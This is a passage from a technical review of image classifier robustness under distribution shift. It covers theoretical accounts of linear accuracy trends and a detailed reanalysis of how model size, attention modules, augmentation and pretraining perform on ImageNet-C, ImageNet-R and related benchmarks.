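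The slope α/γ depends on the shift and not on the classifier. A classifier can depart from the line only through θ·Δ/‖θ‖, the overlap between its own direction and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, and the overlap is typically about 1/√d. The theorem states this as a guarantee. For a classifier that is independent of Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

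| Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) | ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Every linear classifier trained only on samples from D qualifies, whatever its loss function, regularisation or number of training examples.

Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with α = 0.7, γ = 1, β = 0.5, d = 100,000 and σ ≈ 0.032. With these values of α and γ, the line has a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale. An ID accuracy of 76% (probit 0.71) then corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 69% (probit 0.49), and an ID accuracy of 86% (probit 1.08) to about 78% (probit 0.76). At the simulation's settings, a classifier typically deviates from the line by 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 2 percentage points when accuracy is near 69%. With d = 1,000 and the same σ, the deviation would be ten times as large.

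The simulated logistic and ridge regressions, two common linear models, followed the predicted line. So did nearest neighbours and random forests, which the theorem does not cover. Accuracy falls because the classes move closer together relative to the noise, which reduces every classifier's accuracy in the same proportion on the probit scale. The random movement along Δ causes no systematic loss.

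### Three ways off the line

The proof requires the classifier to be independent of Δ and the noise to be equal in all directions both before and after the shift. Miller and colleagues violate these requirements in three ways.

An adversary who knows the classifier can choose Δ to harm it. In one simulation, the adversary sets Δ to −0.03 · θ/‖θ‖ for a chosen classifier. This movement is only 3% as long as the random one, but it points directly opposite that classifier's θ. The overlap term becomes −0.47, so a model with 76% ID accuracy would fall to about 51%, barely better than guessing, instead of 69%. Adversarial pixel changes have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks score between 0% and 10% under attack, while an adversarially trained network cited by Miller and colleagues scores about 65% under attack and 91% on unaltered pictures, so no single line can fit both kinds of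 network. The filtering that produced ImageNet-A is a milder case of a shift chosen to harm a classifier.

Pretraining data can make the classifier depend on Δ. If some training examples come from a source that has also moved along Δ, the learned weights will point slightly in that direction. An overlap of 0.03 adds 0.47 on the probit scale and lifts the OOD accuracy of a model with 76% ID accuracy from 69% to about 83%. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from such a source to the training set. OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and the models trained with each amount lay roughly on their own line. In this model, more data from D only moves a classifier along the original line, and it needs data with information about the particular shift to rise above that line.

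The remaining exception concerns covariance, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose that the original noise has covariance Σ, with more variance in some directions than in others, and that the shift adds isotropic noise, meaning noise with the same variance s² in every direction. Then

[ Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) / Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ]² = 1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θ·Σθ)

Unless Σ is also isotropic, the right-hand side differs between classifiers, so there is no common slope. Miller and colleagues simulated 500 dimensions, 490 with a variance of 1/2 and ten with a variance of 1/200, and added noise with a variance of 1/8. In this setup, a classifier with 86% ID accuracy that uses only the 490 high-variance dimensions has 83% OOD accuracy, because its probit is divided by √1.25. If a classifier with the same ID accuracy uses only the ten low-variance dimensions, its probit is divided by √26 and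 its OOD accuracy is 58%.

Here the training method matters beyond its effect on ID accuracy. A penalty on the squared size of the weights (ridge, or L2, regularisation) discourages large weights in the quiet dimensions, and the simulated models that did well under the shift had stronger L2 penalties. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) did not help. If a shift multiplies the whole covariance by one constant, every classifier's probit shrinks by the same factor and the accuracies fall on a line again.

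Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10, where Gaussian noise had given one of the worst linear fits of any corruption. They evaluated the same models on images with isotropic noise and on images with noise of similar magnitude whose covariance matched that of the CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with the isotropic noise and 0.93 with the matched noise. Isotropic noise may mostly obscure fine detail, where photographs vary little because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Networks that rely on fine detail to different degrees would then lose different amounts of accuracy. The prediction held for trained networks, but the test covered only one kind of noise on one dataset.

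### What the Gaussian model can tell us about deep networks

In the Gaussian model, even dissimilar classifiers can provably fall on a common line, and that line can lie far below equal accuracy on the two distributions. The model also predicts that certain conditions break the line, and one of these predictions held on real images. This does not prove that deep networks fall on a line for the same reason.

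The theorem compares classifiers that all take the same inputs. The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier, but its inputs are features that the earlier layers have learned. These features differ between networks, so the same change in the images can correspond to a different α, γ and Δ in each. Self-attention, augmentation and pretraining can all alter the features, so the theorem does not imply that they leave ρ at zero.

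No one can measure α, γ or Δ from a set of photographs, so researchers have to estimate the slope for a real shift by fitting a line to the accuracies of tested models. The theorem's line also passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, whereas the formula that Miller and colleagues conjecture for real datasets has an offset as well as a slope. They acknowledge that neither their model nor the earlier ones can predict where lines will occur. A complete theory would explain why the line holds on CIFAR-10 under simulated fog but not under simple noise.

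Linear theory can come closer to practice when the network's features stay fixed. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) studies linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. It predicts a probe's OOD performance from the similarity of two probes' directions rather than from ID accuracy. The linear fit had an R² of 0.98 when the similarity measure used the total covariance of the data, and 0.83 when it used the pooled covariance. With probes built from the difference between class means, R² was 0.79. So even with fixed features, how well a line fit the results depended on the choice of covariance and the way the probes were built.

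### A line from shared errors

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, and assume nothing about how the data arise or how the models work. The dominance probability of two models is the chance that the less accurate one classifies an image correctly while the more accurate one gets it wrong. If models with 70% and 80% accuracy made errors independently, their dominance probability would be 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. More accurate models therefore get right most of the images that less accurate models do, along with some others.

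In the ideal case, the dominance probability is zero. Three models that meet this condition might have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The step from 60% to 70% consists of pictures that only the two better models get right, and the step from 70% to 80% consists of pictures that only the best model gets right. A shift may make both groups of pictures rarer or more common. If it changes the frequency of both groups by the same factor, the steps stay in proportion and the three models remain on a line.

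The argument therefore also needs a limit on the shift. Three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers on a picture. Mania and Sra leave out the patterns in which all three are right or all three are wrong. For each of the other six, let p be its probability on the ID data and q its probability under the shift. They require, for every trio of models,

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

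with small values of δ₁, δ₂, ν₁ and ν₂. The omitted patterns can change freely, because they raise or lower all three accuracies equally. A shift can thus add many pictures that every model gets wrong, which lowers the whole line without bending it. Total variation counts that change in full, which is one reason why the older bounds are so loose.

The argument needs both the limit on the shift and the ordering of the models. Without the limit, perfectly ordered models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could score 50%, 90% and 90% on the shifted data, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line through the other two. If the three models instead made independent errors, a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 could give them 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, with the middle model 16.3 points off the line. With ordered models, a shift of that size can put the middle model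 at most 5.5 points off.

Mania and Sra checked the condition on all 274,560 patterns that trios of the 66 ImageNet models produce. Every q lay between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008. For any three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and dominance probabilities of up to 5%, their numerical search found that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three. The real models fit more closely, with one probit line passing within 1 point of all 66, so the conditions explain why the accuracies fall near a line but not why they fall so close to it. Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit may be due to chance, because two straight segments in plain percentages fit almost equally well (R² of 0.997, against 0.998).

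The check was less successful on CIFAR-10.1, where the upper limit had to rise to 2.7p + 0.02. That gives only a weak guarantee, even though the accuracies follow a very straight line. Only patterns with an ID probability of 3% or less needed a limit this high.

A line can also arise without shared errors. In the Gaussian model, two linear classifiers that use different coordinates of x make independent errors. If their accuracies were 76% and 86%, the less accurate one would be right and the other wrong on 0.76 × 0.14, or 10.6%, of examples, a larger share than for any pair of the ImageNet models. The theorem still places both close to the line. An advantage of Mania and Sra's conditions is that researchers can check them on the predictions of real networks. However, the check requires labelled OOD images, so researchers cannot use it to predict a line for a new shift. The conditions also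 do not explain why networks make similar errors, which could be due to the training data, the type of model or something else.

On this account, a new model can have effective robustness if it makes different errors from earlier models, or if it succeeds on pictures that the shift makes much more common. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures, and Mania and Sra guessed that it was dissimilar to the earlier ImageNet models, but they did not test this. It is less obvious why a larger network of a familiar type, trained on the same pictures as the earlier models, would make different errors.

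### Theory about larger models

In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) include model size directly in the theory. Their model passes each input through a layer of fixed random weights and learns only how to combine the resulting features, so the number of features represents its size. The inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance but not the rule that links inputs to labels. They call a shift hard if it puts more weight on directions in which the training inputs vary little. They calculate the exact error in the limit where the input dimension, the number of features and the number of training examples all grow in proportion.

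Two results hold for hard shifts that leave the overall scale of the inputs unchanged, provided that the model has more features than training examples and no added regularisation. The difference between shifted and unshifted error never increases as the model grows. The shifted error is also an exact linear function of the unshifted error:

E_OOD = E₀ + slope · E_ID, with slope ≥ 1

Suppose E₀ is 0.1, the slope is 1.5, and a larger model reduces the ID error from 0.4 to 0.2. The OOD error then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the gap between the two errors falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe the smaller gap as enhanced robustness. But both models lie on the line and have a ρ of 0, so both sides of the dispute could cite this theorem.

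The linear trend holds under a change of covariance here, although such a change broke it in the simulation by Miller and colleagues. The results probably differ because Tripuraneni and colleagues varied only the number of features, while Miller and colleagues also varied the regularisation, which changed how much each model relied on the quiet dimensions. The theorem is also limited to squared error on an ordinary scale, not accuracy on a probit scale, and the trend is strongly curved for models with fewer features than training examples.

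Later work extends the result to other models. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) proves that, for a certain class of shifts, regularised linear models with equal ID error also have equal OOD error, whatever the loss function, sample size or label noise. OOD error always rises with ID error, though not necessarily linearly, and the relation becomes exact only as the dimension grows. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) examines disagreement between random feature models. Baek and colleagues had used agreement between models to estimate OOD accuracy without labels. When a line exists in the random feature setting, disagreement and error have the same slope but can have different intercepts, which would put the label-free estimate off by a constant.

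Theoretical work also describes a case where a larger model improves OOD performance without improving ID performance. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) analyses random feature models under "benign overfitting", where a model fits the noise in its training data without harming its ID performance. The ID loss reaches its minimum while the OOD loss stays a constant amount above its own, and adding parameters can then reduce the OOD loss significantly. A line through the ID and OOD losses cannot explain that improvement, because the ID loss is already at its minimum.

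The mathematics therefore does not settle whether larger networks are more robust than their ID accuracy predicts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images by gradually increasing amounts, tests this on trained networks. Larger versions of DeiT3, a vision transformer, lost less accuracy under its shifts. The researchers then calculated the partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, which removes the part of each that ID accuracy explains linearly. They concluded that better ID accuracy, not the number of parameters, explained the improvement.

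## The study that compared the four methods side by side

Most papers on robustness test a single method. Hendrycks and colleagues tested larger models, self-attention, data augmentation and pretraining on the same images, mostly by making one change at a time to the same network, and built four new test sets to do so. Their tables are detailed enough to check the claim that all four methods improve robustness far more than their effect on in-distribution accuracy would predict. The results support the claim for three of the methods on ImageNet-C, by very different amounts, but clearly support it only for augmentation on ImageNet-R.

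### The new test sets

Most natural shifts change many things at once, but two of the new test sets change one recorded attribute at a time, so researchers can tell which change lowered accuracy.

StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of shopfronts that an object-detection model cropped from Google StreetView. Each picture is labelled with one of 20 business types, such as bakery, bank or car wash, taken from the business's Google Maps listing. The 200,000 training pictures show shops in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, taken with a new camera system. Four shifted test sets, with roughly 10,000 pictures each, differ from the training set in one condition. Two use pictures from earlier years (2017 and 2018), one uses pictures from an older camera system, and one uses pictures from France. Hendrycks and colleagues could not release the pictures, so other researchers can't repeat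 these tests.

DeepFashion Remixed reuses DeepFashion2, a collection of clothing photographs labeled with how each garment appears. In the 48,000 training pictures, the garment is shown at medium scale, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Each of the eight shifted test sets changes one of these attributes, for example by hiding more of the garment or showing it with nobody wearing it. Because a picture can contain several of the 13 garment types, the results are mean average precision (mAP) scores. A higher score means that the model is better at ranking pictures that contain a given garment type above those that don't, averaged over the types.

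The other two sets test ImageNet classifiers directly. For ImageNet-R, the team searched mainly Flickr with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti" and "origami". Crowd workers filtered the results through a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface, and graduate students checked what was left. The team also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not independent. Real Blurry Images is much smaller. It has 1,000 Flickr pictures, which the team found by searching for a class name together with the word "blurry", and it tests whether results on the simulated blurs in ImageNet-C predict results on real ones.

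### The networks

Most of the comparisons start from a ResNet-50 and add one thing:

- Self-attention: squeeze-and-excitation or CBAM, both small attention modules.
- Pretraining: the full ImageNet collection, known as ImageNet-21K, with about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes.
- Augmentation: AugMix, DeepAugment, or style transfer, which repaints the training pictures in the styles of artworks.
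- Simpler noise, for contrast: speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor near 1, and adversarial training.

To test model size, the study used the larger ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 and several ResNeXts, a related design. It also included a version of one ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures.

The tables give one score per network, with no measure of variation across repeated training runs. Some of the networks came from other groups with their own training recipes, so small differences between rows mean little.

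### Simulated corruptions

ImageNet-C provides the clearest counterexample to the hypothesis that ID accuracy entirely determines robustness. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix misclassifies 24.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, slightly more than the 23.9% for a plain ResNet-50. Yet its mean corruption error (mCE) is 53.6, against 76.7 for the plain network. This comparison doesn't require a baseline, because the network with worse ID accuracy does far better on corrupted pictures.

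The other methods also change ID accuracy, so judging them takes a prediction. The paper gives no fitted line for this purpose, but its table includes three networks without any intervention apart from their size and design. A least-squares line through them is

mCE ≈ 1.0 + 3.16 × (ordinary error in %)

The next table compares each network with that line. A negative difference means fewer errors than the line predicts.

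| Network | Ordinary error (%) | mCE | mCE on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 76.6 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 69.6 | −0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) | 20.7 | 66.7 | 66.5 | +0.2 |
| ResNet-50 with CBAM | 22.4 | 70.0 | 71.8 | −1.8 |
| ResNet-50 with squeeze-and-excitation | 22.4 | 68.2 | 71.8 | −3.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 22.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | −6.0 |
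| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 72.2 | −6.9 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 77.5 | −9.2 |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 25.4 | 69.3 | 81.3 | −12.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 74.7 | −14.3 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 77.5 | −23.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 17.8 | 51.7 | 57.3 | −5.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 | −20.1 |

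This calculation is rough because the line is based on three points, its axes are not on a logit or probit scale, and it fails outside a narrow range. For example, AlexNet misclassifies about 43.5% of ordinary pictures and has an mCE of 100 by definition, but the line would give it 139. The table leaves out the adversarially trained ResNet-50 because its error on ordinary pictures, 46.2%, is also outside that range.

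Within that range, the four methods perform very differently. Augmentation lowers mCE far more than expected from the change in ID accuracy, and pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowers it by a moderate amount. The ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram has an mCE 15 points lower than the same network without pretraining, but its higher ID accuracy accounts for more than 9 of those points.

The results for self-attention are less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 with a different codebase and got mCEs of 80.6 and 74.0, about 4 to 5 points worse than the same architectures in the table. They don't give the ordinary errors of these two networks, so part of the difference may reflect lower ID accuracy. Still, CBAM and squeeze-and-excitation beat the line by only 1.8 and 3.6 points, and gains of that size could come from the training code alone.

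The larger models define this line, so they can't be more robust than it predicts. Across the three plain networks, each one-point drop in ordinary error comes with a drop of about 3 points in mCE. This is useful to a developer, but it is also what one would expect if size improves robustness only through ID accuracy. Showing that size does more would require a baseline that includes other ways of reaching the same ID accuracy. These numbers therefore don't support the headline claim that larger models improve robustness far more than their ID accuracy predicts.

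Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment networks to their own testbed and also found that augmentation improves robustness on ImageNet-C. Relative to their baseline, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness (ρ) of 14.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 13.2 for the ResNeXt-101. These were the highest values they found, excluding adversarially trained networks with low accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the ImageNet-C corruptions had a ρ of 13.3. Neither AugMix nor DeepAugment uses those corruptions, so their gains don't come from training on the test.

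### Real blur

The ImageNet-C results matter more if simulated corruptions predict performance on real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compared error on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur with error on the 1,000 real blurry photographs:

| Network | Ordinary error (%) | Simulated blur, average error (%) | Real blur, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
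| with style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| with CBAM | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

The networks rank in nearly the same order on simulated and real blur. Every method that helps with one also helps with the other, but the gains are smaller on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers error by 20 points on the simulated blurs and by 7 on the real ones.

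The paper's version of this table has a mistake in the ResNet-152 row. The results for the four separate blurs (67, 81, 66 and 74) are error rates scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, while the other rows give plain percentages. These four numbers average 72, but the row gives a mean of 58. Converting them with the ratios from the ResNet-50 results gives about 54, 66, 52 and 59, which average 58, so the mean is correct and only the separate values need converting.

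All four methods reduce error on real blur, but again only augmentation stands out once ID accuracy is accounted for. The table has only two plain networks, so the baseline is just a crude line through two points. Along it, each one-point drop in ordinary error goes with a 2-point drop in error on real blur. ImageNet-21K pretraining does 0.9 points better than this line predicts and CBAM 0.8 points worse. Neither difference means much, because with 1,000 pictures each error rate has a margin of about 3 points either way. AugMix by itself does 1.5 points better than predicted, DeepAugment 3.3, style transfer 5.0, and DeepAugment with AugMix 7.6.

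### Renditions

The results on ImageNet-R are less favourable to self-attention and pretraining. The paper's appendix lists five plain networks, two more than for ImageNet-C, and the least-squares line through them has a slope of 4.04. Each point of error removed on ImageNet-200, the ordinary photographs of the same classes, therefore goes with about 4 points on the renditions. All five networks lie within 1.1 points of the line. The other networks compare with it as follows:

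| Network | ImageNet-200 error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Error on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with CBAM | 7.0 | 63.2 | 59.9 | +3.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59.9 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-101 with squeeze-and-excitation | 6.7 | 61.0 | 58.7 | +2.3 |
| ResNet-152 with squeeze-and-excitation | 6.6 | 60.0 | 58.3 | +1.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) with squeeze-and-excitation | 5.9 | 59.6 | 55.5 | +4.1 |
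| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 60.3 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 64.4 | −2.3 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 61.9 | −4.1 |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 67.6 | −9.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 64.0 | −10.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1 | 47.9 | 56.3 | −8.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), Instagram pretraining | 4.1 | 24.2 | 48.2 | −24.0 |

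This estimate is also rough, because the line is fitted to a few untransformed error rates. At the adversarially trained ResNet-50's ImageNet-200 error of 25.1%, it predicts an impossible 133% error on the renditions. Refitting on the logit scale fixes this and hardly changes the main comparisons. CBAM is then 3.2 points worse than predicted, ImageNet-21K pretraining is 2.8 points worse, and DeepAugment with AugMix on a ResNet-50 is 10.6 points better.

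A direct comparison with a plain ResNet-101 also supports the result for CBAM and ImageNet-21K. Both networks have almost the same ImageNet-200 error as the ResNet-101 (7.0% against 7.1%), but their error on renditions is about 2 points higher. Squeeze-and-excitation does even worse. Adding it to each of the three larger networks lowers the error on photographs but raises it on renditions. ID accuracy doesn't determine robustness in these three cases either, but here the methods leave the networks below the line.

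Hendrycks and colleagues report that larger models help on ImageNet-R because they reduce the gap between ImageNet-R error and in-distribution (ID) error, from 56.0 points for the ResNet-50 to 51.9 for the ResNet-152. Since ImageNet-R accuracy rises 4 points for each point of ID accuracy, the gap has to shrink whenever ID accuracy improves. Better design also contributes to the gains of some larger networks. A ResNeXt-50 has fewer parameters than a ResNet-50 (25.0 million against 25.5 million) but a lower error on ImageNet-R (62.3% against 63.9%).

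DeepAugment doesn't seem to depend on one particular image-to-image network. Two networks gave errors of 60.3% and 58.5% when used separately and 57.8% together. Another version, Noise2Net, passes images through an untrained network with random weights, and its error was 57.6%. Combining all three lowered the error to 56.0%.

The Instagram network has by far the lowest error, but its training data probably included renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore discount this result and judge pretraining by ImageNet-21K. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports their caution. It found that CLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures, has much lower effective robustness on renditions if its training set contains only natural images.

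### The reanalysis by Taori and colleagues

Taori and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-R test with their own baseline, which they fitted to many more standard models on the logit scale. DeepAugment with AugMix has a ρ of 11.2 points on the ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 on the ResNet-50, close to the 10.8 from the crude line. They found little benefit from most interventions, but they describe this one as giving substantial effective robustness on renditions.

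Pretraining on extra data gave the highest values of ρ, up to 29.1 points, with networks trained on the Instagram pictures or on Google's JFT collection well ahead of the rest. Several ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on 100 million Flickr pictures had a ρ near zero or below it. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that ImageNet-21K hardly helps. Taori and colleagues asked the makers of the Instagram dataset how many renditions it contains.

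The other kind is adversarial training. The feature-denoising network, with a ρ of 22.7 points, gained accuracy on the renditions but lost it on ordinary photographs. AdvProp, which also trains on adversarial examples, reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any network without extra data, with a ρ of 7.5. The best DeepAugment network in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues reached 52.1%, but it started from a network with lower ID accuracy than the EfficientNet used with AdvProp. In the Hendrycks table, a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training made more errors on renditions than the same network without it. Together, the two papers suggest that adversarial training can help a good deal on this shift, depending on the method and the network.

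### Clothes and shopfronts

On DeepFashion Remixed, ID performance predicts almost everything. The OOD column averages the eight shifted test sets:

| Network | ID mAP | OOD mAP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 55.1 | 22.5 |
| with squeeze-and-excitation | 77.4 | 55.3 | 22.1 |
| with random erasure | 78.9 | 56.4 | 22.5 |
| with speckle noise | 78.9 | 55.8 | 23.1 |
| with DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 23.4 |
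| with style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| with AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 23.1 |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 80.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 22.9 |

Every method leaves a gap of 22 to 23 points. The seven interventions all lie within 0.6 points of the line through the ResNet-50 and the ResNet-152. Even a method aimed directly at one of the shifts helps little. Random erasure, which deletes rectangles from the training pictures to imitate objects that block the view, raises mAP on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which does not imitate hidden objects, raises it more, to 43.2.

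The average hides one large gain. On pictures of garments nobody is wearing, ImageNet-21K pretraining raises mAP from 50.5 to 63.0, about four times its 3.2-point gain on the ID pictures. Without that test set, its average OOD gain would be 1.9 points, less than its ID gain. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss this result, and it may be partly noise because the test set may be small. Their appendix lists one test set with only 480 pictures, but it gives eight sizes for nine sets, so it isn't clear which set that is.

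StreetView StoreFronts tests only augmentation. The results are error rates:

| Network | ID (%) | Older camera (%) | 2017 (%) | 2018 (%) | France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| with speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| with style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| with DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 59.1 |
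| with AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.7 | 55.4 |

Testing on images from a different camera or year adds at most 1.4 points to any network's error, while testing on images from France roughly doubles the error, whatever the augmentation. DeepAugment, which helped a lot on renditions, increases error on both the in-distribution and the French images. AugMix is the only method that improves on the plain ResNet-50 in France, by 1.3 points, and it is also slightly better on the in-distribution images.

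Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation mainly corrects *texture bias*, the tendency of convolutional networks to recognise objects more by their surface patterns than by their shape. A painted or embroidered dog has the shape of a dog but not its fur, so a network that relies less on texture should do better on ImageNet-R. French shopfronts differ in architecture and signs, and scrambling textures does not prepare a network for those differences. The strong result for style transfer on renditions fits this account, since style transfer replaces the textures in training pictures but keeps most of the shapes. The researchers did not measure how much each network relies on texture, so their explanation rests on the pattern of gains and losses across test sets.

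### The plus-and-minus table

Hendrycks and colleagues summarize their evidence in a table they call highly simplified. A plus means there is evidence that the method helps, and a minus means there is evidence against it or no evidence for it.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | not tested |
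| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |
| Diverse augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |

The table's plus and minus signs do not follow a single standard. Larger models get a minus on DeepFashion Remixed, even though the ResNet-152 scored 2 points higher in OOD mAP than the ResNet-50, because the ID score rose too. They get a plus on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, although ID accuracy also improved there. If the stricter standard used for DeepFashion Remixed applied throughout, larger models would get no clear plus except possibly on ImageNet-A, where the way its makers filtered the images makes it hard to choose a baseline.

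On ImageNet-A, the informative comparison is between a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which classifies 11.4% of the images correctly, and a plain ResNet-152, which classifies 6.1% correctly despite its better ID accuracy. Squeeze-and-excitation (6.2%) and CBAM (6.9%) barely exceed the ResNet-152, and DeepAugment with AugMix reaches 3.9%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K therefore appears to give higher accuracy than ID accuracy would predict on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, but lower on ImageNet-R.

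Reversals of this kind led Hendrycks and colleagues to propose that robustness is multivariate, meaning that no single property of a model fully determines how well it performs under natural shifts. They recommend testing on many shifts. Their tables support the hypothesis, since the effects of attention and pretraining reverse between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. But it is easy to confirm, because it takes only one method that helps on one natural shift and not on another at equal ID accuracy. It also doesn't specify how many separate kinds of robustness exist or which shifts belong together.

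Taori and colleagues' testbed provides stronger evidence for the same idea. They correlated ρ on simulated corruptions with ρ on each natural shift across their non-standard models. The correlation was 0.65 for the worst frames in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, 0.25 for ImageNetV2, 0.06 for ObjectNet and 0.02 for ImageNet-A. A model's ρ on simulated corruptions therefore predicts almost nothing about its ρ on some natural shifts.

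### What remains in dispute

Both groups accept that in-distribution accuracy strongly predicts accuracy under distribution shift. They also accept that models trained with DeepAugment and AugMix do better on corruptions and renditions than their in-distribution accuracy predicts, while models pretrained on ImageNet-21K do not do better than predicted on renditions. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, which is consistent with its failure to improve robustness on images of clothes and shopfronts.

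Researchers still disagree about how well ImageNet-C predicts robustness on real pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness, but they base this on 1,000 blurry photographs, and blur is only one of the four families of corruption among its 15 corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that ρ on simulated corruptions correlates only weakly with ρ on ImageNet-R across all their non-standard models (0.35). The correlation was 0.76 among interventions other than adversarial training, so ImageNet-C may be a fair guide to how augmentation methods in particular perform on renditions. It was a poor guide to how they perform on pictures of objects generated by a diffusion model. *ImageNet-D* (2024) found that style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment all lower mCE but do no better than the baseline network on such pictures, and sometimes do worse.

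Basart, a coauthor of the Hendrycks paper, restates the hypothesis in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) as the claim that ID accuracy entirely determines *natural* robustness. The dissertation also credits the Taori study with finding that pretraining helps too. Results on ImageNet-C cannot directly refute this version of the hypothesis, because the corruptions in ImageNet-C are synthetic. The refutation has to come from natural shifts, where the Hendrycks paper's strongest evidence is for one combination of augmentations on renditions and real blur.

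## Experiments on model size and self-attention

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether self-attention improves robustness. Nearly all image classifiers were convolutional networks at the time, and the study used "self-attention" to mean two small modules that can be added to such a network. The term now usually refers to the central operation of vision transformers, a different type of network that became popular soon afterwards. The modules work differently from this operation, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

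### Three mechanisms with one name

A convolutional layer produces a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned feature appears at each position in the picture. Squeeze-and-excitation rescales the channels in three steps:

1. It averages each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel.
2. A small two-layer network turns this list of averages into one weight between 0 and 1 for each channel.
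3. The module multiplies every number in a channel by that channel's weight.

Distant parts of a picture can affect each other this way, but only through averages that contain no information about position. CBAM starts with a similar channel step, which uses each channel's maximum as well as its average. It then computes the average and maximum across channels at every position, and a small convolution turns these two grids into one weight per position. CBAM can therefore strengthen one region and weaken another, but it never compares two regions directly.

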